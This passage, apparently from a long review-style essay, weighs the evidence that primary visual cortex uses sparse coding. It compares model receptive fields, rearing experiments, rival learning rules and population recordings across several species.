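The model had 1,536 spiking units and was trained on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch evoked about 75 spikes across the whole network. The units developed blobs, Gabor-like patches and long edge detectors. Gabor fits succeeded for 299 model units and 116 of the 250 macaque cells, and the model's shapes covered the full range of the macaque's. This is a weaker test than matching how common each shape is, and it leaves out more than half of the recorded cells.

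SAILnet removes an objection to the second premise by showing that a network under some of the brain's main constraints can learn a sparse code with realistic fields. It also slightly supports the third premise. *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images* lists several other networks that respect some or all of these constraints, but they either work much as SAILnet does or have not been shown to learn closely matching fields. However, SAILnet came nine years after Ringach's measurements, so its makers knew which field shapes it needed to learn. It also simplifies the cortex by having its units inhibit one another directly, whereas excitatory neurons in the cortex do so through separate inhibitory cells. Its riskier predictions concern wiring, for example that inhibition should be strongest between neurons with overlapping fields.

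### Animals reared with abnormal visual input

All these comparisons use animals that grew up with normal vision, so they do not show whether the receptive fields were learned from visual experience. Some of the fields' structure is present before an animal first opens its eyes, and much of it develops even in animals reared in the dark. A model that learns from photographs might therefore arrive at the same fields as a cortex that learned little from visual input.

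In *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013) tested sparse coding against experiments in which physiologists had altered what kittens saw. This is a harder test because an inborn plan cannot by itself explain why receptive fields differ between animals with different visual experience, and because the model has to produce a different result for each kind of input with the same learning procedure.

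Hunt and colleagues cut pairs of patches, one for each eye, from 18 stereo photographs of natural scenes. They filtered the patches to imitate six kinds of rearing and trained three algorithms on them: independent component analysis, k-means clustering (which sorts patches into groups around learned templates) and a product of experts (a probabilistic model whose filters rarely respond strongly). The table gives results for the product of experts. With normal input, 17% of its units were monocular, responding essentially to one eye.

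| Rearing | Cats | Model |
|---|---|---|
| One eye covered | In an early experiment, 1 cell in 84 responded to the covered eye | No unit responded more strongly to the covered eye |
| Eyes covered in turn | 91% of cells monocular in the first experiment, fewer in a later one | 89% of units monocular |
| Artificial squint | About 80% of cells monocular | 2% of units in the most binocular category |
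| One eye covered, with some normal vision each day | Both eyes recover, but depth perception stays poor | Both eyes recover, with fewer strongly binocular units |
| Horizontal stripes for both eyes | More cells prefer the experienced angle | More units prefer horizontal |
| Horizontal for one eye, vertical for the other | Over half of cells monocular | 31% of units monocular |

The direction of change is right in every row, although the last effect is much too small. These results considerably strengthen the second premise, because they show that the model's fields depend on visual input much as a cat's do.

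Many of the cat experiments date from the 1960s and 1970s, so the simulations did not quite predict their results. The simulations also left room for adjustment. In the two stripe conditions, 10% of the training patches were left unfiltered, because most oriented fields disappeared without them and earlier modellers had found that this mixture matched the animals better. Hunt and colleagues suggest that these unfiltered patches may stand in for structure that exists before the eyes open, but say this needs further work.

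The results also don't single out one kind of sparse coding. The three algorithms did about equally well, except that independent component analysis showed a weaker recovery when one eye was covered most of the time. Each unit's output in that algorithm is a plain weighted sum, so the rearing results cannot show that neurons compete to represent an image. Other binocular findings fit sparse coding less well. Hunter and Hibbard (2016), in *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*, note that independent component analysis produces pairs of receptive fields whose offset between the eyes is nearly always a whole or half multiple of the stripe spacing. Recordings from mammals don't show this bias.

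Hunt and colleagues also proposed an experiment in which animals would grow up seeing mostly noise, with each pixel varying independently and only a few differing strongly from grey. When the model is trained on such noise, its receptive fields shrink to small spots, mostly without a preferred angle, even if half of the input is natural scenes. Noise with the same variance but a bell-curve or uniform distribution has much less effect. Finding such receptive fields in an animal would be stronger evidence than any row of the table, because the prediction came before any data and depends specifically on sparseness.

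### Effects from outside the receptive field

Receptive field shapes and rearing experiments are mostly evidence about what the dictionary contains. Sparse coding also affects how units respond once the dictionary is fixed, because units with overlapping patterns compete. Physiologists have long known that a stimulus outside a neuron's receptive field can change its response to a stimulus inside the field, even though the outside stimulus has no effect on its own. For example, some V1 neurons respond less to a bar when it extends beyond the field, which is called end-stopping.

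An example with a row of four pixels shows how competition produces this. One unit's pattern covers the middle two pixels with weights of 0.71, and another's covers all four with weights of 0.5. Both patterns have length 1, and they overlap by 0.71. The threshold is 0.1, as in the two-pixel example.

| | Short bar (0, 1, 1, 0) | Long bar (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Short unit's match with the bar | 1.41 | 1.41 |
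| Long unit's match with the bar | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Short unit's activity | 1.31 | 0 |
| Long unit's activity | 0 | 1.90 |

Lengthening the bar leaves the short unit's match unchanged, so a filter with a threshold would respond equally to both bars. In the competitive network, the long unit inhibits the short one by 0.71 × 1.90, or about 1.34, which leaves the short unit a drive of 0.07, below the threshold.

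Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, looked for nonclassical effects in a full-sized network. They trained a dictionary on natural scenes, ran the locally competitive algorithm on it, and repeated published physiology experiments on 72 of its units. They found end-stopped units, as well as units that responded less to a grating as it grew past the receptive field or when a second grating crossed it at right angles. As contrast rose, the range of orientations that drove a unit stayed about the same, whereas it would widen in a filter with a threshold. They used the same settings throughout and did not design the dictionary or the network to produce any of these effects.

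They also compared averages across the population with recordings:

| | Recordings | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in surround suppression between high and low contrast | 0.06 (macaque) | 0.02 |
| Best stimulus size at low contrast relative to high contrast | 2.3 (macaque) | 1.16 |
| Response with a crossing grating, as a share of the response without it, at low contrast | 0.11 (cat) | 0.59 |
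| The same share at high contrast | 0.71 (cat) | 0.95 |

The model reproduces the trends but not always their sizes. Zhu and Rozell suggest that part of the gap arises because real neurons' responses level off at high contrast and the model's do not.

This is probably the best support for the second premise, because the model reproduces many effects that are quite unlike the match in shape that first made it famous. It is also the only result here that bears directly on competition. But the model matched the population well only when the network was stopped early. Zhu and Rozell gave it about a thirtieth of a second for each frame of a moving grating. When they let it settle, far more units fell completely silent than in most recordings from V1. The settled state is the one that minimises the objective function, so the realistic variety came from a network that had not finished optimising.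 By changing the sparseness setting and the settling time, Zhu and Rozell could also reproduce findings that seemed to conflict with the main ones. They speculate that the sparseness setting reflects differences in species or anaesthesia, which is possible. But if changing a setting lets the model fit two conflicting results, either fit is weaker evidence for the model unless someone measures that setting independently.

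Zhu and Rozell's network also reproduces these effects only over short distances. *Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects* objects that most of the effects in experiments come from stimuli reaching far beyond the recorded neuron's receptive field, while units in the network interact directly only if their patterns overlap. Reproducing the wider effects would require extending the model, for example with direct connections between units whose patterns do not overlap, or with feedback from a second layer, as in *Sparse Deep Predictive Coding captures contour integration capabilities*.

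Zhu and Rozell report that rival models had mixed success. Earlier models based on predictive coding, or on neurons scaling down one another's responses, reproduced some of the effects but were not known to show the same variety across a population. The PC/BC model, which has a different objective from sparse coding, had already reproduced most of the effects in single units, but nobody had yet tested whether its population was as varied. PC/BC also produces very sparse activity, and Zhu and Rozell thought it might be related to the sparse coding model at a deeper level.

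Even if V1 computes a sparse code, that doesn't show how V1 is wired. Zhu and Rozell warn that several circuits could carry out their equations. Local inhibitory neurons might produce the competition, or nonlinear processing on the way into the cortex might have the same effect. The competition might work by subtraction, as in their network, or by division.

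## The case that the match comes from natural images, whatever the mechanism

The case for sparse coding depends on rival models doing worse at reproducing V1's receptive fields. Many rivals do about as well, at least on the small, striped receptive fields that made the 1996 model famous. Natural images are full of edges, and a learning procedure sensitive to more than pairwise correlations will usually develop filters for them. If so, V1's oriented fields are good evidence that V1 has adapted to natural images, but poor evidence about how it adapted or what the fields are for.

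### Independence instead of sparseness

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, got similar filters with a different goal. Like Olshausen and Field, they treated each patch as a weighted sum of patterns, but they didn't penalise activity. They used independent component analysis to look for filters whose outputs are statistically independent. This method has as many filters as pixels, and each output is a weighted sum of the pixels, so it needs no inference step.

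Independence requires more than a lack of correlation. Strict whitening removes every pairwise correlation and gives all directions in the data the same variance. The outputs then stay uncorrelated under any rotation of the filters, and principal components correspond to just one of these rotations. To choose among them, Bell and Sejnowski passed each output through an S-shaped curve and adjusted the filters to maximise the joint entropy of the results. If the curve suits the data, this also minimises the information that the outputs share.

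Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels, taken from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar subjects. Most of the filters were localised and oriented. Their outputs had an average kurtosis of 10.0, against 3.7 for principal components and 0 for a bell curve. Most of the filters were also very fine, unlike Olshausen and Field's 1996 set. But when Bell and Sejnowski ran their method on Olshausen and Field's prefiltered photographs, they got patches of several sizes, much like the 1996 set, so part of the difference came from the preprocessing.

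However, independent component analysis is closely related to sparse coding. Bell and Sejnowski suspected that both methods produce roughly the sparsest outputs possible, and using their S-shaped curve amounts to assuming that the independent components have long-tailed distributions. It isn't very surprising that two such similar methods agree. The sceptical case is much stronger if there is a general reason to expect learners that look quite different to agree.

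### One learning rule behind many models

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, gave such a reason. Take one neuron with a list of inputs x and a list of connection strengths w. It computes the weighted sum w·x and fires at a rate y = g(w·x), where g is a curve that turns input into firing. In a Hebbian rule, each connection changes in proportion to its own input and to some function h of the firing rate. Putting the two curves together gives

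Δw ∝ x f(w·x), where f(u) = h(g(u))

Brito and Gerstner keep the length of w fixed, so only the shape of the receptive field can change. Learning then depends only on the inputs and the curve f.

Sparse coding with a single unit follows this rule. The cost for one patch is ½|x − wy|² + λS(y). When w has length 1, the best activity satisfies y + λS′(y) = w·x, so y depends only on w·x. With the absolute-value penalty, for example, y is w·x − λ above the threshold λ and zero below it. The dictionary update is the activity times the reconstruction error:

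y(x − wy) = xy − wy²

The second term only shortens w, so fixing its length cancels that term. The remaining term is x times a thresholded version of w·x, so the sparseness penalty affects only the shape of f. With several units, each learns from the part of the input that the others have not yet represented.

In independent component analysis, the neuron is linear and the nonlinearity comes from the learning rule. Models of synaptic plasticity, the process by which connections strengthen and weaken, also fit the scheme. The Bienenstock–Cooper–Munro rule of 1982 uses h(y) = y(y − θ), which weakens active connections when the neuron fires moderately and strengthens them when it fires strongly. Brito and Gerstner combined a detailed model of a spiking neuron with a plasticity rule fitted to measurements from visual cortex. The resulting f is zero for weak input, becomes negative as input grows,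 and then rises steeply.

The rule tends to increase the average of F(w·x), where F(u) is the area under f between 0 and u. Another two-pixel camera shows why so many curves lead to the same filter. It produces four pictures equally often: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Filter A is (1, 0), and its outputs are 1, −1, 0 and 0. Filter B is (0.71, 0.71), and its output is always 0.71 or −0.71. Both outputs have a variance of 0.5, but A's output is 0 half the time and B's is never 0.

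| f(u) | Average F for A | Average F for B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| u³ | 0.125 | 0.063 | A |
| u − 0.5 when u is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.031 | 0.011 | A |
| −u³ | −0.125 | −0.063 | B |
| u | 0.25 | 0.25 | Neither |
| u² | 0 | 0 | Neither |

In whitened photographs, a small oriented filter corresponds to filter A. Its output is usually near zero and occasionally large, as Field had found, while a random filter's output has shorter tails.

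Brito and Gerstner tested ten curves on fully whitened patches from the photographs that Olshausen and Field had used. Five came from existing models: one from plasticity models, three from different sparseness penalties and one from independent component analysis. The other five included u³, which amounts to maximising the kurtosis of the output, and the trigonometric curve −sin u. With seven of the ten curves, a single neuron developed a localised, oriented filter. Reversing the sign of any of those seven produced a shapeless, random-looking pattern.

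The remaining three curves were exceptions. With f(u) = u, the neuron can respond only to variance, which whitening makes equal in every direction. The other two were symmetric, with f(u) = f(−u). As in the last row of the table, such a curve has an average F of zero whenever each image is as common as its negative. Photographs are not perfectly balanced, so with these two curves the neuron developed localised fields, but without a preferred angle.

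Changing the sign of f reverses which filters score highest, so Brito and Gerstner concluded that about half of all possible curves should work. That fraction counts mathematical functions and is not the probability that a biologically realistic rule will work. Among the realistic families, any curve that is zero for negative sums and rises faster than a straight line for positive ones should succeed. Other families work only within limits, and an S-shaped curve centred on zero fails.

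The result also shows that oriented fields can arise without an overcomplete dictionary or sparse population activity, both of which sparse coding theorists had linked to them. A lone neuron can have neither, yet it learned an oriented filter. Defenders of sparse coding can fairly answer that every successful curve favours a filter with long-tailed output, which is close to lifetime sparseness. So sparseness still matters, but as a property of natural images under certain filters. The neuron needs a learning rule that is sensitive to this property, but it doesn't need to be part of a sparse code.

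Whitening matters a good deal here. Brito and Gerstner repeated the simulations with the 1996 preprocessing filter, which leaves some excess coarse variation in these photographs. Small networks then learned patterns that covered most of the patch, much like principal components. A network of 1,000 competing neurons learned more local patterns. The signals that reach V1 are probably not perfectly white either, so a real cortex may still need competition, or a limit on how far connections reach, to learn local patterns.

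### How much efficiency the filters bring

Efficient coding also suggests that V1 has oriented filters because they remove redundancy that earlier stages leave behind. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) measured how much redundancy these filters remove. Their main measure was multi-information, which is the sum of the outputs' individual entropies minus their joint entropy. It is zero when the outputs are independent. They used 7-by-7-pixel patches, in colour and in greyscale, from photographs taken around Bristol.

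On the grey patches, decorrelating with a random rotation reduced the multi-information by 3.13 bits per component compared with the raw pixels. Independent component analysis reduced it by a further 0.08 bits, or 2.4% of its total reduction. That share was 3.2% for colour patches, and larger patches gave about the same result. The randomly rotated filters achieve nearly all of the reduction even though they have no orientation or regular shape.

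Independent components also did worse than principal components in a test borrowed from image compression. Eichhorn and colleagues rounded the outputs to fixed steps, rebuilt the images, and compared the number of bits with the error in the pixels. For the same error, principal components needed up to one bit less per component. Principal components lie at right angles to one another, so converting back to pixels doesn't magnify the rounding errors. The look of the filters has little to do with it. When Eichhorn and colleagues rescaled both sets of outputs to equal variance, the two codes performed almost identically. The test shows that orientation brings no gain in this kind of compression, but it isn't a reason to expect V1 to contain principal components.

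A third comparison poses the biggest problem for the efficiency argument, because it used a model in which the filters' shapes make no difference. The model assumes that the probability of a whitened patch depends only on the length of the vector of its values, which is roughly the patch's overall contrast. Two numbers describe how those lengths vary. The table gives the average log-loss on new patches in bits per component, where a lower figure means the model describes natural images better.

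| | Grey | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Random decorrelation | 1.94 | 1.95 |
| Independent component analysis | 1.85 | 1.78 |
| Length only | 1.65 | 1.67 |

For colour patches, independent component analysis had more than 10,000 parameters and still performed worse than the alternative. Its outputs are clearly not independent. Eichhorn and colleagues shuffled each output separately among the patches, which would have left the statistics unchanged if the outputs were independent, but the statistics changed markedly.

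If orientation contributes so little, then redundancy reduction is a weak explanation of why V1 has oriented filters, though it may still explain how V1 could learn them. A learning rule can improve a filter through small gains, so Brito and Gerstner's neuron can reliably learn an oriented filter even when that filter is only slightly better than the alternatives. The fact that a learning rule finds oriented filters therefore doesn't show that the brain gains much from them.

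Zhaoping (2014) goes further in *V1 and information coding*. She argues that most of the redundancy in images is pairwise and that the retina already removes much of it, so V1 is unlikely to be devoted to removing the rest and must have some other important function. Eichhorn and colleagues explicitly decline to draw that conclusion, because the higher-order structure of images carries much of what people see in them and a small percentage may still matter. They claim only that oriented linear filters capture little of this structure.

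The restriction to linear codes is important because Eichhorn and colleagues did not test an overcomplete code with competing units, which they thought might describe images at least as well as the length-only model. Their measures exclude the energy a brain could save by using fewer spikes. The size of the gain has also been disputed. Earlier groups reported gains of about 20% for grey images and more than 100% for colour. Eichhorn and colleagues used the same colour photographs as the group with the highest figure, could not reproduce its result, and published their code.

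### Slowness, classification and chance wiring

Objects in a scene usually persist from one moment to the next, even when the brightness of individual pixels changes quickly. Several researchers have therefore proposed that V1 extracts features that change slowly. In *Temporal Coherence, Natural Image Sequences, and the Visual Cortex*, Hurri and Hyvärinen trained filters on natural video so that a filter responding strongly at one moment would tend to do so again 40 milliseconds later. They obtained localised, oriented filters of several sizes and called the principle an alternative to sparse coding.

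Lies, Häfner and Bethge (2014), in *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning*, got a different answer. They grouped filters into pairs, added the squared outputs within each pair, and looked for pairs whose total changed as little as possible over time. The resulting filters were waves that ran across the whole patch. When they maximised sparseness instead and kept everything else the same, the filters became localised. When they combined the two goals, sparseness was mostly responsible for the local shapes.

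The conflict probably comes from the objectives. Hurri and Hyvärinen's measure is high for a filter that stays quiet for long periods and then responds strongly for a while. With squared responses and a delay of zero, the measure is the average fourth power of the output, which is the kurtosis when the output's variance is fixed. Their version of slowness is therefore fairly close to sparseness.

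Animal experiments also count against slowness as the source of simple cells. Matteucci and Zoccolan (2020), in *Unsupervised experience with temporal continuity of the visual environment is causally involved*, degraded the continuity of what young animals saw. The animals developed fewer complex cells, and these were impaired, but their simple cells developed normally. *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation* notes an older finding that cats reared under a light flashing eight times a second kept the spatial structure of their simple-cell receptive fields, though the fields were wider.

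Training a network to classify photographs is a goal still further from Barlow's. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Many of the 96 filters in its first layer are striped patches at various angles and widths, and others are blobs of colour. The training rewarded correct labels, with no term for rebuilding the image or keeping activity sparse. AlexNet has little in common with the 1996 model except that both were trained on photographs, so it is a better example for the sceptics than independent component analysis.

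All these systems learn from images, but Ringach (2007), in *On the Origin of the Functional Architecture of the Cortex*, proposed that a cat's first oriented fields need no learning. Some of the retina's output neurons respond to light at the centre of their fields (ON cells) and others to dark (OFF cells). Each type is spread fairly evenly over the retina, and the two arrangements are independent, except that two cells can't sit in the same place. As a result, an ON cell's nearest neighbour is often an OFF cell.

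In Ringach's model, a cortical cell adds up nearby inputs, with weights that fall off with distance equally in all directions. If one ON cell and one OFF cell dominate the sum, the cortical cell gets a light-preferring region beside a dark-preferring one. It then responds best to an edge at right angles to the line between the two regions, so its preferred angle depends on where the retinal cells happen to lie.

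This would explain why oriented fields develop even in animals reared in the dark. These include ferrets that, according to *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence on the development*, had no visual experience even through closed eyelids. If chance wiring produces these first fields, natural image statistics explain them no better than sparse coding does. But Ringach acknowledges that the model's fields are less elongated than real ones, and he offers the model only as an account of the initial state, which later activity would maintain and modify.

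Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008) proposed an answer to the problem of early receptive fields in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retina. The researchers generated blotchy patterns with similar advancing fronts, applied independent component analysis to them, and got localised, oriented filters. A more realistic simulation of retinal waves also produced such filters. So a cortex could learn an efficient code before birth and keep refining it afterwards.

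In the controls, neither white noise nor noise with only the pairwise correlations of photographs produced structured filters, so the learner doesn't impose oriented filters on every input. Patterns with sharp fronts are enough to produce them, so the input doesn't have to be photographs.

### Which findings separate the rivals

The evidence supports the claim that almost any suitable learner trained on natural images will develop localised, oriented filters, provided that "suitable" excludes learners that rely only on pairwise correlations. The other evidence for sparse coding was the variety of receptive field shapes in macaques and the effects of abnormal rearing, which rival models have explained less consistently.

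| | Localised, oriented fields | Variety of shapes in macaques | Abnormal rearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | Yes | Yes, after changes to the penalty or dictionary | Right direction in all six conditions |
| Independent component analysis | Yes | No, too many stripes and no blobs | Mostly, but one recovery is too weak |
| Nonlinear Hebbian learning | Yes, with whitened input | Varied shapes, not compared with recordings | Reproduces the effect of a squint |
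| Slowness | With some objectives | Not compared | Simple cells survive loss of continuity |
| Chance wiring | Oriented but too short | No | Covers only the stage before vision |

The macaque shapes count against the original forms of both sparse coding and independent component analysis, but it is less clear that they favour the repaired forms of sparse coding. Brito and Gerstner found that the shapes depended more on the size of the network and on the preprocessing than on f. In their simulations, the fixed penalty per active unit, which Rehn and Sommer had credited with the improved match, did give shorter fields, but going from 50 neurons to 1,000 made a larger difference. A modeller can therefore get a better match for reasons unrelated to the principle under test.

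The rearing results are hard to explain by chance wiring alone, since the layout of the retina doesn't depend on what an animal sees. They are much less useful for telling the learning models apart. Brito and Gerstner simulated a squint by giving the two eyes unrelated image patches, and their model neuron developed a receptive field for one eye only. With unrelated inputs, a one-eyed filter has a longer-tailed output than a two-eyed one, and all five curves from existing models favoured the one-eyed filter. Hunt and colleagues' three algorithms probably agreed so closely for much the same reason.

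By Bayes' rule, the odds between two accounts after a result are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the result's probability under the first account divided by its probability under the second. If the result is equally likely under every account, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however striking the result looks. The numbers below are invented, and the three accounts are assumed to be the only possibilities.

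| | V1 infers sparse activities | V1 learns from images without competition | Chance wiring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of finding oriented fields | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Probability after finding them | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of the rearing results | 90% | 80% | 5% |
| Probability after those as well | 52% | 46% | 1% |

Oriented fields don't change the probabilities here, even though they have a 95% chance under sparse coding. The rearing results nearly rule out chance wiring but barely affect the choice between the other two accounts. If experimenters found neurons silencing their neighbours in the way that inference requires, and this result had an 80% chance under sparse coding and 10% under the other accounts, the probability of sparse coding would rise to about 90%.

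A likelihood ratio of 1 is not evidence against sparse coding, and the ratio depends on which alternative sparse coding is compared with. In 1996 the leading alternatives included principal components, which predict patterns spread across the whole image patch. The match with simple cells was strong evidence for sparse coding over principal components, and it still is. But it became much weaker evidence for sparse coding in general as researchers found other learning methods that produce the same filters.

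The calculation also requires mutually exclusive accounts, and the usual labels, "sparse coding" and "nonlinear Hebbian learning", overlap. Brito and Gerstner derive sparse coding as a form of nonlinear Hebbian learning, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two V1 uses. The columns of the table instead differ in whether V1 neurons compete until only a few of them account for the image.

Some findings favour sparse coding's rivals. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* (2023) points out that training sparse coding or independent component analysis on video tends to produce filters that build up and fade symmetrically in time. In real V1 neurons, the build-up and fading are asymmetric. A model trained to predict the next moments of a video would have an advantage over sparse coding if it produced this asymmetry, even if the two models'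 filters looked identical in a still image.

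## Whether V1 makes its activity as sparse as it can

If V1 neurons compete until only a few of them account for an image, V1 should have about as little activity as an accurate description of the image allows. The rival accounts also predict fairly low activity, because a neuron tuned to one angle, width and place rarely receives its preferred pattern. Most of Field's filters gave values near zero on natural photographs without any competition. Low activity is therefore evidence that neurons are selective. To support sparse coding in particular, researchers need evidence that V1 reduces its activity further than selectivity alone would.

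Activity would be sparsest if no neurons fired, but then it wouldn't describe the image. In the 1996 model, the modeller chooses how much error to accept in exchange for less activity, so the theory doesn't predict what percentage of neurons will be active. It predicts that V1 couldn't describe the image equally well with less activity, and that disrupting the competition between neurons should make the activity less sparse.

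### Wider stimuli and sparser responses

The best-known recordings supporting sparse coding come from Vinje and Gallant's *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (2000). They recorded from 61 neurons in two awake macaques and showed them films that imitated what a neuron receives as an animal's gaze jumps around a photograph. The film covered either the neuron's receptive field alone or a circle two, three or four times as wide. Average lifetime sparseness rose from 41% with the smallest film to 52%, 61% and 62% with the wider ones.

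The neurons' responses also became less alike as the film widened. Vinje and Gallant treated each neuron's responses to successive frames as a list of numbers and calculated the angle between pairs of lists. The angle is 0° if two neurons' responses rise and fall in proportion and 90° if the neurons never fire to the same frame. The average angle was 51° with the smallest film and 67° with the widest.

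A fixed filter confined to the receptive field can't explain these changes, because the image inside the field stayed the same. Competition can explain them, as it silenced the short unit in the four-pixel example when the bar grew longer. But suppression from the surroundings might serve a purpose other than sparseness, such as adjusting a neuron's sensitivity to the contrast of the scene. Vinje and Gallant also found about the same sparseness with random gratings as with natural films when the stimuli were one and two times as wide as the field, so the effect may not depend on the structure of natural scenes. *Population code in mouse V1 facilitates readout of natural scenes*, however, reports that natural films evoked a sparser code in mice than control films did.

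It is harder to say whether 62% is high. A useful benchmark is the exponential distribution, in which low firing rates are common and higher ones steadily rarer, and which has an index of 50%. The responses to Vinje and Gallant's widest film can fall on either side of this benchmark, depending on the time window. The index was above 50% when they analysed each frame of about 14 milliseconds separately, but only 45% when they averaged the responses within each fixation.

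### How many neurons respond to one image

Vinje and Gallant compared neurons they had recorded in different sessions, but calcium imaging lets researchers watch hundreds of neurons at once, using dyes or proteins that brighten when a neuron fires. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, imaged 1,225 neurons in one awake macaque and 982 in another while the animals viewed 2,250 natural images. On average, a given image drove about 0.5% of the neurons above half their own maximum response.

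The average neuron also passed half its maximum for about 0.5% of the images. With this measure, the averages over neurons and over images have to agree, because both equal the share of all neuron-image pairs that produced a strong response. Tang and colleagues nevertheless took the agreement to show that population sparseness is comparable to lifetime sparseness.

The weaker responses also carried information. When Tang and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5% of responses, a decoder identified the image about half as often as it did with all of them. It needed the strongest 30% to 40% to come within 1% of full performance. Counting only the strong responses therefore leaves out much of the activity that distinguishes one image from another.

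Yoshida and Ohki (2020), in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, found a similar pattern in anaesthetised mice. About 85% of neurons responded to at least one of 200 images, but only 2.5% responded to any given image. Roughly 20 neurons were enough to reconstruct an image as well as the recorded population allowed, and adding weakly responding neurons made the reconstruction worse. But the reconstructions were rough, with a typical correlation of 0.33 between their pixels and those of the original.

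How sparse the activity appears also depends on the measure here. Only 2.5% of neurons passed Yoshida and Ohki's test for a response, but the population sparseness index was 0.36, well below the exponential benchmark. The responses were sparser than a linear model of each neuron predicted. Adding a curve that damped weak outputs and boosted strong ones made the predictions sparser. Such a curve can operate in each neuron separately, so the extra sparseness doesn't require competition between neurons.

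Electrode studies may also give a biased picture, because experimenters have often tuned their stimuli to individual neurons. The Allen Institute's survey of mouse visual cortex, which de Vries and colleagues described in 2020, used standard stimuli instead. The survey imaged more than 63,000 neurons in six cortical areas, according to *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*. It showed a set of 118 natural images 50 times each, according to *MouseNet*, which uses the data to test a model of mouse vision. Repeating the images makes estimates of a neuron's average response more reliable. But even a complete and accurate count of active neurons would not show whether fewer could have done the same job.

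### How many dimensions the code uses

Another large study, by Stringer and colleagues (2019), measured how many independent patterns of activity the population uses. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* describes how they recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 while showing 2,800 natural images at least twice each. They kept only the variation that recurred when an image was repeated, which removes activity unrelated to the stimulus. The responses varied along roughly a thousand dimensions.

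Stringer and colleagues also found that the variance along the nth largest dimension falls roughly as 1/n. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar decline in macaques, though from only 166 neurons. With 1,000 dimensions and an exact 1/n decline, the largest dimension would hold 13% of the variance and the largest ten would hold 39%. If the neurons were uncorrelated and varied equally, those shares would be 0.1% and 1%. V1 therefore keeps a good deal of redundancy. The review *The fractal brain* places V1's code between an efficient code with no redundancy and a robust code with some.

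These results count against the idea that V1 removes as much redundancy as possible, but they are little evidence about sparseness. For the camera with four pictures, the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) give one active output per picture, and rotating them by 45 degrees makes both outputs active every time. Both codes still have two dimensions with equal variance, so sparseness and dimensionality need separate tests. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, which is otherwise favourable to sparse coding, acknowledges recent evidence that V1 responses are "neither sparse nor low dimensional".

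### Growing ferrets and anaesthetised rats

Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, compared the sparseness of V1 activity under different conditions, so they did not have to decide how sparse is sparse enough. They reasoned that a system optimised for sparseness should become sparser as it learns and be sparsest when the animal is awake.

They tested both expectations in a sparse coding model with 48 elements for 36-dimensional image patches. Sparseness rose throughout learning, because patterns suited to natural images let fewer elements describe each patch. To imitate anaesthesia, they weakened the connections between the model's units and left its input unchanged. Sparseness then fell, since units that no longer inhibited one another responded to the same part of the image. In the two-pixel example, removing the inhibition lowers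 the population sparseness index from 1 to 0.03.

The ferret experiment used 15 animals, ranging from 29 or 30 days old, when their eyes open, to 151 days. Each awake ferret watched scenes from a film, the trailer for *The Matrix*, for 25 minutes in total while 16 electrodes recorded from V1. All three measures of sparseness fell with age:

| Measure | Correlation with age |
|---|---|
| Lifetime sparseness | −0.65 |
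| Population sparseness | −0.75 |
| Share of recording sites below an activity threshold | −0.79 |

The sites also became more dependent on one another with age (correlation 0.73). This conflicts with Barlow's original idea that a sensory code should remove redundancy.

Berkes and colleagues recorded 39 units in three adult rats, awake and at four depths of isoflurane anaesthesia, while the rats watched a film shot on a walk in a forest. All three measures of sparseness rose as the anaesthesia deepened, the opposite of what the model predicted. Berkes and colleagues concluded that V1 does not actively optimise sparseness. They attributed its high sparseness to a probable side effect of its neurons being selective, and concluded that anaesthesia had exaggerated this sparseness in many earlier studies.

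Most units in both experiments combined spikes from several neurons. Berkes and colleagues argue that this lowers the absolute sparseness values without affecting comparisons between conditions. Their argument is reasonable if each electrode picks up about the same number of neurons in every condition. That assumption is safer for the same rats on different doses than for ferrets of different ages.

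One weakness of the rat experiment is that lower firing can by itself raise the sparseness index. Berkes and colleagues counted spikes in 25-millisecond bins, and firing slowed under isoflurane. If spikes arrive at random at a steady average of m per bin, the lifetime index of the counts is about 1/(1 + m). A neuron whose firing is unrelated to the film would then score 0.5 with an average of one spike per bin and 0.8 with an average of one spike every four bins. Vinje and Gallant had noted that sparseness values from single spike trains are too high for a similar reason. But Berkes and colleagues also used a threshold measure that they intended to be insensitive to overall firing rates, and it rose too, so slower firing may not explain the whole effect.

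The other weakness is that isoflurane may change what the eyes send to the cortex. Berkes and colleagues checked for this by flashing the screen 3.75 times a second, and found that the response stood out from the background about as clearly under anaesthesia as without it. But *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* (Boissonnet, Tripodi and colleagues, 2023) found that the nerve fibres leaving the retina typically had a baseline rate of 20 spikes per second in awake mice and 2 under isoflurane. Under isoflurane, most fibres still followed flicker at 3.75 cycles per second, but only 13% followed it at 15, compared with 47% in awake mice. If rats are similar, the screen flashed too slowly to reveal the problem, and the anaesthetic changed the input as well as the competition.

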